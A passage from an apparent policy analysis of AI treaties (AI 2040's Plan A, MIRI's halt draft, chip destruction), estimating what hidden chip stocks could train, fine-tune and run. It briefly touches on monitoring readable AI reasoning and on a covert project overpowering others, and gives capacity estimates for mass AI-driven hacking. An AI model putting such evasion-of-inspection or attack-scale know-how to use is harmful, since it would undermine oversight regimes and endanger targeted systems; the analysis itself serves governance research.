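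More chips would also let developers choose safer designs, which may need more computing power to reach the same ability. For example, they could keep using models that reason in readable text, which people can monitor, instead of more efficient models that reason in an internal code.

The decision to publish AI research drew the sharpest disagreement. One commenter on the launch post argued that researchers would sooner or later find and publish a method efficient enough to make a superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which no limit on giant data centres would help. The commenter wanted legal restrictions on sharing AI research, like those on military radar and nuclear weapons. AI 2040 had argued that companies would invest less in new methods if they could not keep them secret. The commenter answered that most past advances came from researchers who published their findings, including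 the Google team that developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

The authors reply that they intend to slow the discovery of methods, mainly through regulation. One of them has conceded that regulators, rather than publication, must do most of the slowing. They point out that some methods are hard to copy, such as techniques that work only on a very large scale or software tuned to particular chips. They think restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant added that if Washington and Beijing shared methods but kept them secret from everyone else, either government could still cheat by running a dangerous method in secret.

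AI 2040 bases its view of sudden breakthroughs on the historical record. New designs that leap ahead using far less computing power than frontier systems have been rare, and people have long tried to imitate the brain without success. AI 2040 would consider the risk greater if Plan A increased the effort going into such discoveries. The argument is reasonable for an average year, but Plan A has to hold for ten years, with millions of expert-level AIs at work in the later ones.

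The percentages in the table may also understate how useful the leak would be. Plan A lets companies study new methods and publish them, and regulators then forbid the ones they consider too dangerous. Declared projects would obey, but a covert project would have a public list of powerful methods that its rivals had agreed not to use. The authors reply that the project would still lack the computing power to exploit them quickly.

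### Dry tinder

Davidson accepts most of the plan's logic but thinks the growth of the declared stock is itself a danger, because if the deal collapsed, countries would resume the race to superintelligence with vastly more chips than before. He compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry wooden structures to study the fire.

Plan A assumes that the declared stock grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If every tenfold increase makes the final sprint five times as fast, the sprint would be 25 times as fast after a collapse of the deal in 2033 and about 600 times as fast after one in 2040. A sprint that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to attempt it, and each would have a reason to move first. One of the plan's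 authors puts the chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50%.

Readers discussing *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong disputed the most extreme figures. Some research steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce a result, take the same time however many chips are available. A 600-fold acceleration would mean removing almost every such delay at once. The objection weakens the "less than a day" figure more than it weakens Davidson's general point, since even a tenfold acceleration would leave governments little time to react.

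Plan A anticipated the problem. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a race after the deal collapsed might run on ten or a hundred times as much computing power, so the two sides should be ready to destroy the data centres they had built since the deal. In the scenario, the United States puts its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular coded permission from the other to keep working. If one side cheats, the other destroys the cheater's chips and expects to lose its own in return. Both keep a reserve in "cold storage" about as large as their stocks before the deal.

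Davidson doubts that this would work. Detecting a violation might take days, which could be too long if the sprint takes two weeks. A cheat could copy its models elsewhere before the strike, or send troops to defend its data centres. Above all, the injured side might decide not to strike. Fear of retaliation deters a first nuclear attack, but here it would discourage a government from punishing a cheat, because that government would lose its own data centres too. By the mid-2030s it would also have to destroy chip factories and robot industries, which would make up most of the economy.

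*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the scenario, argued that a state might trigger the destruction for unrelated reasons, for instance because its economy depended less on AI than its rival's. Experts might also disagree about whether a dangerous sprint had begun, whereas radar can show that missiles are in the air. The essay also objected that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. The Plan A team replied that even without one, open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present race, and they invited better proposals.

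The hidden share shrinks because the declared stock grows, so it would rise again if the deal failed and the two sides destroyed that growth as planned. If they kept a reserve equal to the 200 million H100e that existed before the deal, the roughly 450,000 hidden H100e still working in 2040 would make up about 0.23% of the world's computing power, close to their share at the start. If the two governments had agreed on a smaller reserve, as some of the team suggest, the share would be higher than it had ever been. The covert project would also have had ten years to study published methods. If neither side destroyed its chips, the hidden ones would stay negligible, but the two sides would be racing with the enormous declared stock.

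Davidson proposes the reverse of Plan A. Governments would stop building AI chips and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better methods. He admits that this makes covert projects more dangerous, since methods leak. To limit the leak, he would tighten security and favour methods that work only on large systems or on chips that covert projects lack. He leans towards starting this way because governments could add chips later, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres.

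A reader of Forethought's newsletter thought limiting methods was meaningfully worse than limiting chips. The reader argued that progress through methods is harder to predict, and that governments can count chips but would struggle to agree on which research to forbid. The AI Futures Project has not settled the question, and lists a version of Plan A that limits chips instead of methods among the alternatives worth working out. That version would give up the growth in declared computing power that makes an error in the starting count matter less over time.

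## MIRI's halt and proposals to destroy chips: a hidden stock against a fixed limit

AI 2040's Plan A relies on ten years of growth in declared computing power to make hidden chips unimportant. MIRI's draft of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would hold AI near its present level, possibly for decades, while researchers work out how to build superintelligence safely. It caps the size of training runs and lets the leading states cap chip production. Under such a cap on training runs, the danger from a hidden stock depends on whether it can perform a fixed number of operations, however many chips everyone else has.

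### Limits in FLOP and clusters of 16 chips

Under the draft, states would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. They would also ban further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23 FLOP, because developers have already published the weights of many large models and nobody can take them back. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site and could use only methods from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

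The top limit is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect models trained with present methods to be dangerous, partly to leave room for those methods to improve. A covert run just above the limit would therefore break the agreement but might not produce a dangerous model.

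To enforce the limits, states would move every "covered chip cluster" into a declared site that inspectors can monitor. A cluster is covered if its chips together exceed 16 H100s in computing speed or memory (1,280 gigabytes), and if they are in one place, share a fast network or work on the same job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. States would have 120 days to find these clusters and submit a register of their locations and chips, which they would update every 90 days. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so a state could not hide working chips by reporting them as broken.

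An appendix proposes starting with the largest clusters. The table lists the appendix's deadlines beside the time each cluster would need to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculated these times assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed.

| Cluster size, H100e | Deadline for monitoring | Days to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 |
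| 100 | Day 100 | 117 |
| 16 | Year 2 | 731 |

Except in the top row, each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a banned run. An owner who started training on the first day would barely reach the limit before inspectors arrived. (The two years allowed for the smallest clusters do not match the 120 days in the agreement's text.) Working in stages also gives states more chances to hide chips, as the draft's commentary acknowledges.

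The deadlines have no effect on a cluster that inspectors never find. Scher and colleagues, like Koopmanschap and Barten, think detection becomes doubtful at around 1,000 chips, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

The draft agreement allows "challenge inspections" of suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 a year in each country, but only if its executive council consents unanimously. The council's first two members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies, whistleblowers and the threat of force, which the draft permits as a last resort.

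### A thousand H100s for a month

Suppose a state leaves 1,000 H100s out of its declaration and uses them for a run of 10^24 FLOP. The time it takes is:

time = training FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × fraction of peak speed achieved)

An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If these chips average 35% of that speed in a real run, together they perform about 3.5 × 10^17 operations per second and finish in 33 days. Under MIRI's more optimistic assumptions, they would need 11.7 days.

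Better chips elsewhere do not change this result. A thousand Rubin chips could do the run in about eight days, but the H100s would still need 33, even if the declared stock had grown a hundredfold. Only breakage slows them down. At a failure rate of 1% a year, the chips left after ten years would need 37 days. At 9%, which probably overstates how often H100s fail, they would need 86.

A state with 1,000 hidden chips could also go well past the limit by running them longer. In about 100 days, the chips could match the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. The 100,000 hidden H100e in the earlier example could reach 10^24 FLOP in eight hours.

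### New chips under the halt

The draft would let factories keep making AI chips if inspectors could track each one from fabrication to installation in a declared cluster. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop. The executive council could also limit yearly output to what owners need to replace ageing chips and expand modestly. States would also ban research into more efficient chips, partly because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide.

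These rules would remove most of the reasons for a hidden stock to fade. If nobody designs better chips, the newest chips hidden on the first day would remain as good as any made later. Hidden chips would still break as before, and the declared stock would still grow a little. If "modest" expansion meant 5% a year and 1% of the hidden chips failed each year, a hidden share of 1% would still be 0.56% after ten years.

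MIRI's figure of "only a few years" for an AI chip's life may be right in a market where Nvidia releases a better model almost every year. Under a halt, owners would have little reason to retire a working chip, so they would probably keep each one until it broke, as would a covert project.

### Destroying most of the chips

Some proposals for a deal between the United States and China would have both countries destroy chips. In one version, each country destroys an agreed fraction of its stock when AI reaches a certain level of ability. Inspectors can watch a chip being crushed much more easily than they can prove that a working chip is not being used for forbidden research. Supporters concede that a well-run deal with monitoring would be better, since the chips could then be used for safety research or ordinary commercial work.

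Destruction makes an error in the count more serious. If 5% of a country's chips were never counted and it destroys 90% of the others, 9.5% remain in the open and 5% remain hidden. The country keeps 14.5% of its original stock, instead of the 10% that the deal intended. In general:

fraction remaining = (1 − uncounted fraction) × (1 − fraction destroyed) + uncounted fraction

The table applies this to a country with 5% of its chips uncounted.

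| Counted chips destroyed | Stock the deal meant to leave | Stock really left | Hidden chips as a share of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 34% |
| 99% | 1% | 6% | 84% |

Suppose two countries start with equal stocks and one hides 5% of its chips. After a 90% cut, the cheating country has 45% more chips than its rival, and after a 99% cut it has almost six times as many. Deeper cuts therefore need a more accurate count. To keep the number of chips left within 10% of the intended number, inspectors could miss about 1.1% of the chips before a 90% cut, but only about 0.1% before a 99% cut. The 5% accuracy that optimists expect of intelligence agencies would be good enough for a deal to halve the stocks.

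The error could be much larger than 5% in China, where smuggled chips provide about a third of the computing power, by Epoch AI's median estimate. If the count missed all of them, a 90% cut in the rest would leave China with 40% of its original computing power.

If factories made no more chips, waiting would not correct the error in the starting count, because declared and hidden chips would break at about the same rate.

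Other people would dismantle the whole supply chain, including the chip factories and the machines that equip them. They argue that governments could close the key companies quickly, because there are few of them and most are in the United States and allied countries, and could then buy back any stray chips at a generous price. They admit that this would miss some chips, and they think it becomes less effective the longer governments wait, because there are more chips to find and better published models to run on them.

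One AI 2040 author thinks that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but worries that a covert project with 100,000 chips, which would matter little under Plan A, might then matter a great deal. The author imagines a world in 2040 that has learned to live with few computers, where talks about how to restart AI safely have dragged on for years. Meanwhile, the covert project has made its methods ten or a hundred times as efficient as those of 2030 and is a few years away from automating AI research.

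The idea's proposer was less afraid of covert projects, and thought that governments frightened enough to blow up their own chip factories would probably not want to run a covert project. If one did, spies had a better than 70% chance of finding it, and the other side would then bomb it. Even a successful project would have to build robots and factories before it could overpower anyone, and this construction would be conspicuous in a world without advanced industry of that kind. Another participant answered that each government could still gain power by building slightly stronger AI than its rival. On that view, fear would lead governments to agree on a lower limit but would not remove the temptation to exceed it.

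MIRI considered calling for chips to be destroyed and decided against it. It accepts that destruction would lengthen "breakout time", the time a state would need to build superintelligence after abandoning the agreement, because a state without chips or factories might need a decade or more to rebuild. But Scher and colleagues did not think this was clearly worth losing all the useful work that chips do, given that inspectors could monitor them. A hidden stock further weakens the case for destruction, because a state that has kept 100,000 chips can start without a factory.

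### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic progress also makes hidden chips more useful, though researchers disagree about its speed. MIRI's draft assumes that the computation needed falls threefold each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold, based on a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about sixfold for recent models, and points out that better algorithms have the same effect as more chips.

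The newest review of these figures, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026, for the research organisation GovAI), examines whether AI could speed up its own development without more chips. The answer depends more on the rate of efficiency progress than on all other inputs combined, yet estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. One estimate is that the pretraining computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which means it falls by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3).

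Part of the disagreement comes from how hard the rate is to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its estimates by looking for models that match an earlier model's ability with less computation. It warns that a careless version of this method could turn a fivefold saving within one month into a 5^12-fold improvement per year.

The rate of algorithmic progress may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or 2.7 times a year, but its own measurements on small models suggest that the gain at about 10^16 FLOP could be only twentyfold, or 1.35 times a year. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred million times larger, and 1,000 H100s can reach it in a month, so the rates for large models are probably more relevant to a hidden stock.

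Progress has also come in jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the gain it measured at the scale of 2023 models, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer replacing an older design. MIRI's draft cites a much smaller estimate, in which the transformer gave a 7.2-fold saving, or about two years of normal progress. By either estimate, the average yearly rate is a poor guide to any particular year. A covert project could make almost no progress for five years and then several years' worth at once, with little warning for anyone else.

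### Progress against breakage

A project that keeps up with better methods has, in effect, a growing stock of chips:

effective stock = chips at the start × (1 − yearly failure rate)^years × (yearly gain in efficiency)^years

The hidden stock becomes more useful each year if efficiency improves by a factor of more than 1 / (1 − failure rate). If 1% of chips fail each year, methods need to improve by only about 1% a year to make up for the loss. At a 9% failure rate they need to improve by 10%, and at 20%, the rate for Titan's defective older cards, by 25%.

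The table starts with 1,000 hidden H100s and shows how many H100s a project using only the original methods would need to match the hidden stock five years later.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | 1% of chips fail each year | 20% of chips fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A research ban that works completely | 950 | 330 |
| 1.1 times | A slow leak, for illustration | 1,530 | 530 |
| 1.35 times | Gains measured on very small models | 4,300 | 1,500 |
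| 1.8 times | Low end of the 95% interval that Tadepalli gives | 18,000 | 6,200 |
| 2.7 times | Its central estimate | 136,000 | 47,000 |
| 6 times | Estimate cited in *From AGI to ASI* | 7.4 million | 2.5 million |

A stock that loses a fifth of its chips every year still becomes more useful at any of the measured rates. The figures in the bottom rows are probably too high for a covert project, because they assume that it learns of every improvement as soon as a free industry would have found it. The calculation also applies only to reaching a fixed level of ability. If declared projects may use the same methods, their effective stocks grow too, and a covert project gets no closer to overtaking them.

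The same arithmetic supports the worry about 100,000 hidden chips in 2040. A tenfold to hundredfold gain from better methods over ten years means 1.26 to 1.58 times a year, which is slow by past standards. If 1% of the chips failed each year, those left in 2040 would be equivalent to between 0.9 and 9 million H100s using the methods of 2030. At 20%, only about 10,700 would survive, but they would still be equivalent to between 107,000 and 1.1 million, so even the tenfold gain would just offset the losses.

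Progress also undermines the threshold for declaring chips. Scher and colleagues point out that, at their assumed rate, the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks to a third of its size each year. A threshold of 16 H100s would fall below one H100 within three years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor people's home computers, which the draft calls morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

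### Banning research as well as chips

MIRI's answer is for states to also ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on training methods that spread a run over many small sites. The ban would also cover funding, teaching and publishing such research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

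The agreement's technical body would also test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If these models became more capable for the same computation, the body would know that methods were improving despite the ban, and could lower the limits. Lower limits would bind the declared projects, but a covert project would already be ignoring them. For hidden chips, the tests would serve mainly as a warning that they had become more dangerous.

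To check the research ban, inspectors would interview scientists, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this may be feasible because the field's core is small. They estimate the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps a few hundred people are critical to developing the best models. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI.

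The draft predicts that a determined intelligence service would notice any large project with many researchers and chips, but it has less confidence about small ones. A few people working on a different approach to AI might need only ordinary computers, and the draft describes checking on them as a complex task that would need continual effort and revision. The evidence is also harder to recognise than a chip, since a researcher can memorise a new training method.

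One critic of Plan A's milder rules on research doubted that they could slow progress in methods by more than a factor of two. The critic expected officials to be slow and distracted by other disputes, and to agree on a ban only after companies had copied a new technique. Halving the speed of progress would reduce the yearly improvement from 2.7 times to about 1.64 times, still well above the 1.25 needed to offset losing a fifth of the chips every year. MIRI's ban is far stricter, but it would have to suppress nearly all progress before breakage could reliably reduce what a hidden stock can achieve.

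A hidden stock would benefit most from a halt on new chips without a halt on research. Davidson's alternative to Plan A, which Forethought published, comes close to this. One of his safeguards is to tailor new methods to hardware that covert projects lack, but this is hard to combine with a halt on new chips. Without new chip models, the hidden and declared stocks will largely contain the same models, and a method tailored to the declared chips will also run well on the hidden ones.

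## DeepSeek's R1 and Nvidia's H20: fine-tuning and running models on few or weaker chips

A covert project may not need to pretrain a model. Developers have published the weights of many large models, so a state with hidden chips can download one, fine-tune it and run as many copies as the chips can hold. Pretraining runs like Shavit's are then a poor measure of what the hidden chips can do. The compute needed for fine-tuning and inference matters more, and fine-tuning now takes far more compute than it did in the best-known case.

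### R1: 512 chips for less than two weeks

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek built it from V3, its own general model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts V3's training at 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Pretraining took about 96% of the hours.

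*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes what came next. A first version, R1-Zero, learned by reinforcement learning alone. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, mostly in mathematics, programming and science, and a program checked whether the final result was right. Training then made the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, in proportion to a score:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the 16 answers) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

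R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million answers, 512 in each of 10,400 steps. Its score on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek then trained R1 with a similar method, adding worked examples to make its reasoning easier to read.

Training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, and R1 took another 80 hours on the same chips. Preparing training examples took 5,000 chip-hours, bringing the total to 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rent, about 5% of what V3 had cost. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, so 1,000 hidden H100s could do the same work in about six days, and 100 could do it in two months.

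Even a strict treaty might not clearly forbid a run like R1's fine-tuning. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that chips reach only 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pretraining, because they spend so much time generating text. On that assumption, R1's fine-tuning took between 3 × 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, roughly within the range that MIRI's draft would allow with inspectors' approval.

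The $294,000 covers only the runs that produced the finished models. DeepSeek had first tested the method on a smaller model, using A100s. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. If R1's fine-tuning was a similar share of the work behind it, the whole project took between 650,000 and 1.5 million chip-hours, or one to two months on 1,000 H100s. A project that copies a published method can skip many of the experiments. With data on only three companies, Denain and Wu could not tell whether those behind the frontier save computing this way.

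### A hundred times more fine-tuning by 2026

R1's figure is out of date. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) reports that MiniMax used 512 H800s for three weeks of reinforcement learning when it fine-tuned its M1 model in mid-2025. That is about 258,000 chip-hours, or 1.8 times R1's total.

American developers were scaling up fine-tuning much faster. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so fine-tuning alone drove 18 months of improvement. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published their models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any fine-tuning. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores as 127 and 149 on a capability index that Anthropic compiles from many tests. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with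 OpenAI's* (2026) reports a smaller gain across three versions of Claude Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

The clearest recent example for a covert project is Composer 2.5, a programming model that the American company Cursor released in May 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says it started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Build Fast with AI and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) both say that 85% of the computing power behind Composer 2.5 went to Cursor's own training, which included some continued pretraining. The share for R1's own training was 5%. If the other 15% of Composer 2.5's computing power was Moonshot's, and Kimi K2.5 took as many chip-hours as V3, Cursor used about 16 million chip-hours, roughly a hundred times as many as R1's own training.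 Moonshot's real figure could be quite different, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss figures, and Radar Digital reports Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. If that figure includes reinforcement learning, it is also an upper limit on the compute used to fine-tune those frontier models. The table compares these amounts of fine-tuning with what a hidden stock of chips could do. The Claude row assumes that chips reach 10% of peak speed.

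| Model | Fine-tuning, chip-hours | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, January 2025 | 147,000 | 6 days | 1.5 hours |
| MiniMax-M1, mid-2025 (reinforcement learning only) | 258,000 | 11 days | 2.6 hours |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 (rough estimate) | 16 million | 1.8 years | 6.6 days |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 280 million | 32 years | 117 days |

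The shortest times are theoretical, because nobody can spread a small job evenly over 100,000 chips. In 2025 a thousand hidden chips were enough to fine-tune a model close to the best available. By 2026 they could do only a modest version of that work, while 100,000 chips could still do all of it within a few months. Lambert, who runs the open-model laboratory Trillium Labs, similarly writes in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) that complete fine-tuning at the frontier is rapidly becoming less accessible because of the resources it takes, much as pretraining did by early 2023.

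Analysts disagree about how much a small stock of chips gains from more fine-tuning. The philosopher Toby Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in computing power for inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He concluded that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the charts have few points and no numbers on the axis for computing power, and that developers have probably made reinforcement learning much more efficient since. If Ord is right, a project with few chips will soon run out of easy gains, but if Epoch AI is right, the same chips will get further each year.

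*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found, in experiments on much smaller models, that extra pretraining is the better use of a small computing budget and that reinforcement learning deserves a larger share as the budget grows. A project with a small hidden stock of chips can still devote nearly all its computing to reinforcement learning if it starts from published weights, because the pretraining is already done. Without those weights, the finding would suggest that a small stock is less useful.

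### Why a chip with 15% of the speed can write faster

Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, since the model has to write millions of answers to learn from. Arithmetic speed can matter little for inference, as Nvidia's H20 shows. American export rules limited arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth, so Nvidia designed the H20 for China with slow arithmetic and fast memory. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 15% of the H100's rate, but reads memory at 4.0 terabytes per second against the H100's 3.35. IFP found it about 20% faster than the H100 at inference, which matches the ratio of the two bandwidths.

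A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. To generate one token for one user, a chip reads all 70 gigabytes and does about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in all.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read the parameters | 20.9 milliseconds | 17.5 milliseconds |
| Time for the arithmetic | 0.14 milliseconds | 0.95 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second, at best | 48 | 57 |

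The H100's arithmetic circuits work less than 1% of the time, so making them faster would not help. Arithmetic speed matters more when the chip serves many users at once, because it reads the parameters once for everybody but does separate arithmetic for each user. In this example, the H100 would overtake the H20 with more than about 22 users, but if conversations are long, memory runs out first. A conversation of 10,000 tokens takes up about 3.3 gigabytes in a model of this type. After loading the parameters, the H100 has 10 gigabytes left, enough for three such conversations, while the H20 has 26 gigabytes, enough for seven.

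The H20 takes more than six times as long as the H100 to read a long prompt, a task limited by arithmetic speed. This is a handicap for an AI agent that has to read a large body of code before changing any of it. Saving the results of earlier reading helps, since the chip then processes only the new text.

IFP wanted the American government to limit memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic speed, and a treaty's starting count also misses bandwidth if it measures only arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's conversion uses 8-bit arithmetic, so an H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e. IFP thought China already had roughly a million H20s in early 2025. A declaration would count them as 150,000 H100e, but when memory bandwidth is the limit they could generate as much text as 1.2 million H100s. Most of them were legal imports that China has little reason to hide. But if a count missed a batch of such chips, its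 error in H100e would understate their value for inference about eightfold.

Older chips such as the A100 benefit from the same effect. Ornn also calculated what open-weight models cost to run in September 2026 under normal load, when servers answer requests as they arrive. On gpt-oss-120b, a million tokens cost $0.29 on the A100, $0.47 on the B200 and $0.64 on the H100. On the older model, which uses all 70 billion of its parameters for every token, the A100 was the most expensive at $0.75, against $0.68 for the H100 and $0.39 for the B200. Rents matter little to a project that already owns its chips, but Ornn also observes that long-running agents, batches of tests and reinforcement learning all tolerate delay, so their operators can use whatever hardware is cheapest. Hidden chips would probably do similar work.

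### How many copies 100,000 H100s could run

Kimi K2.5 suits a worked example because Cursor has shown that outsiders can build on it. According to Build Fast with AI, it has about one trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for each token. The larger Kimi K3 has since overtaken it. The table gives the assumptions and results for 100,000 working H100s in servers of eight.

| Quantity | Assumption or result |
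|---|---|
| Storage | 4.26 bits per parameter, as for Kimi K3, so about 530 gigabytes |
| Memory per server | 8 × 80 = 640 gigabytes |
| Copies of the model | One per server, so 12,500 |
| Memory left per server | About 110 gigabytes |
| Length of each task's text | 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel |
| Memory for each text | About 7 gigabytes, as in DeepSeek-V3's compact design |
| Tasks running at once | 15 per server, so 187,500 |
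| Speed | 20 tokens per second for each task |
| Total output | 3.75 million tokens per second, or 324 billion a day |

The speed is the weakest assumption. For each token, a server has to read at most 17 gigabytes of active parameters and 7 gigabytes of saved text. Its eight chips together read 26.8 terabytes per second, so 15 tasks could each get about 74 tokens per second. The example assumes just over a quarter of that, because data also have to travel between chips and the servers have to read new prompts. Expert engineers might reach two or three times the assumed speed, and a team without help from Nvidia might fall short of it.

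These figures vary considerably with the model and chip. Each copy of Kimi K3 needs three servers, so the same stock could run about 4,200 copies. OpenAI's much smaller gpt-oss-120b fits on one chip, so the stock could run 100,000 copies. A100s with 80 gigabytes would hold as many copies of Kimi K2.5 as H100s, but run them at about 60% of the speed. H20s have 96 gigabytes each, so every server would have room for 33 long texts instead of 15.

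Breakage would reduce the number of copies only gradually, because a faulty chip interrupts only the copy on its own server. At the 1% failure rate used earlier, about 11,900 copies would still run after five years if technicians can swap chips between servers.

The stock looks small compared with a leading developer's. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates for Epoch AI that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At the rents that Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, that would pay for 1.5 to 3 million H100s running continuously. A stock of 100,000 H100s would be 3–7% of that. If Anthropic's spending keeps growing fourfold a year, the share will fall to about 1–2% after a year.

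A hidden stock of 100,000 H100s also becomes smaller relative to xAI's clusters. In June 2025 Colossus, one of the largest clusters in the world, had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer Blackwells, according to IFP. The hidden stock would have equalled over a third of its computing power. By May 2026 Cursor was preparing to train a model on the equivalent of a million H100s at Colossus 2, ten times the hidden stock.

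### Research, hacking and training data

A hidden stock of 100,000 H100s could, however, support automated research on something like the scale of a leading company's in mid-2026, though with a weaker model. Anthropic estimated that research led by AI took about 12% of its computing power for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If Anthropic had used all its chips for research and development, 12% would have been 180,000 to 360,000 H100e. It also used chips to serve customers, so the true figure must be lower.

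AI 2040 expects covert projects to be slow because their agents' experiments would need chips too. A covert project would have to split its few chips between running agents and testing their ideas, while a large developer has plenty for both.

Generating synthetic data, text that a model writes for training other models, requires less of the rest of the stock. At 324 billion tokens a day, the 12,500 copies would take about 46 days to write 14.8 trillion tokens, the size of V3's pretraining data. Much of this output would be useless without some way to check it. DeepSeek avoided this problem by using questions with verifiable answers, and then used 800,000 examples to train six smaller models, of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, to reason in a similar way. Epoch AI warns that small models trained heavily on a larger one's output seem more brittle than their test scores suggest.

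A project that relied on published weights for cyber operations would start several months behind the best closed models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's cyber tests, matches the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026. That is a small gap for an attacker who needs only one unrepaired flaw and could run a hundred thousand tasks at once to search different parts of a target's software. Aarne and Petrie argue that owners of larger chip stocks can defend themselves by using better models to find the same flaws first, but this works only if somebody installs the repairs. Epoch AI also found in October that American adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Claude Fable 5 launched. That is mildly reassuring about everyday crime, but it is weak evidence about what a state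 could do to a chosen target.

A covert project might also use its whole stock on a few hard problems. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that some recent models keep improving when given far more computing power per task than they had in training. He expects this to make dangerous abilities harder to test for, since a tester who uses a normal amount per task will not see what a model can do with much more. If he is right, what a hidden stock can do depends on how its owner divides it among tasks as well as on which weights it runs. Declared projects could use the same technique with many times the chips.

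Access to the strongest models may become the main constraint, because they are closed and a covert project would have to steal their weights. Memory is less of a limit than it first appears, though with a fixed stock of chips, a larger model means fewer and slower copies. A model ten times the size of Kimi K3 would need about 187 H100s, so 100,000 H100s could still run roughly 520 copies. But each copy would span 24 servers, and the links between servers are much slower than those inside one, so every task would take longer.

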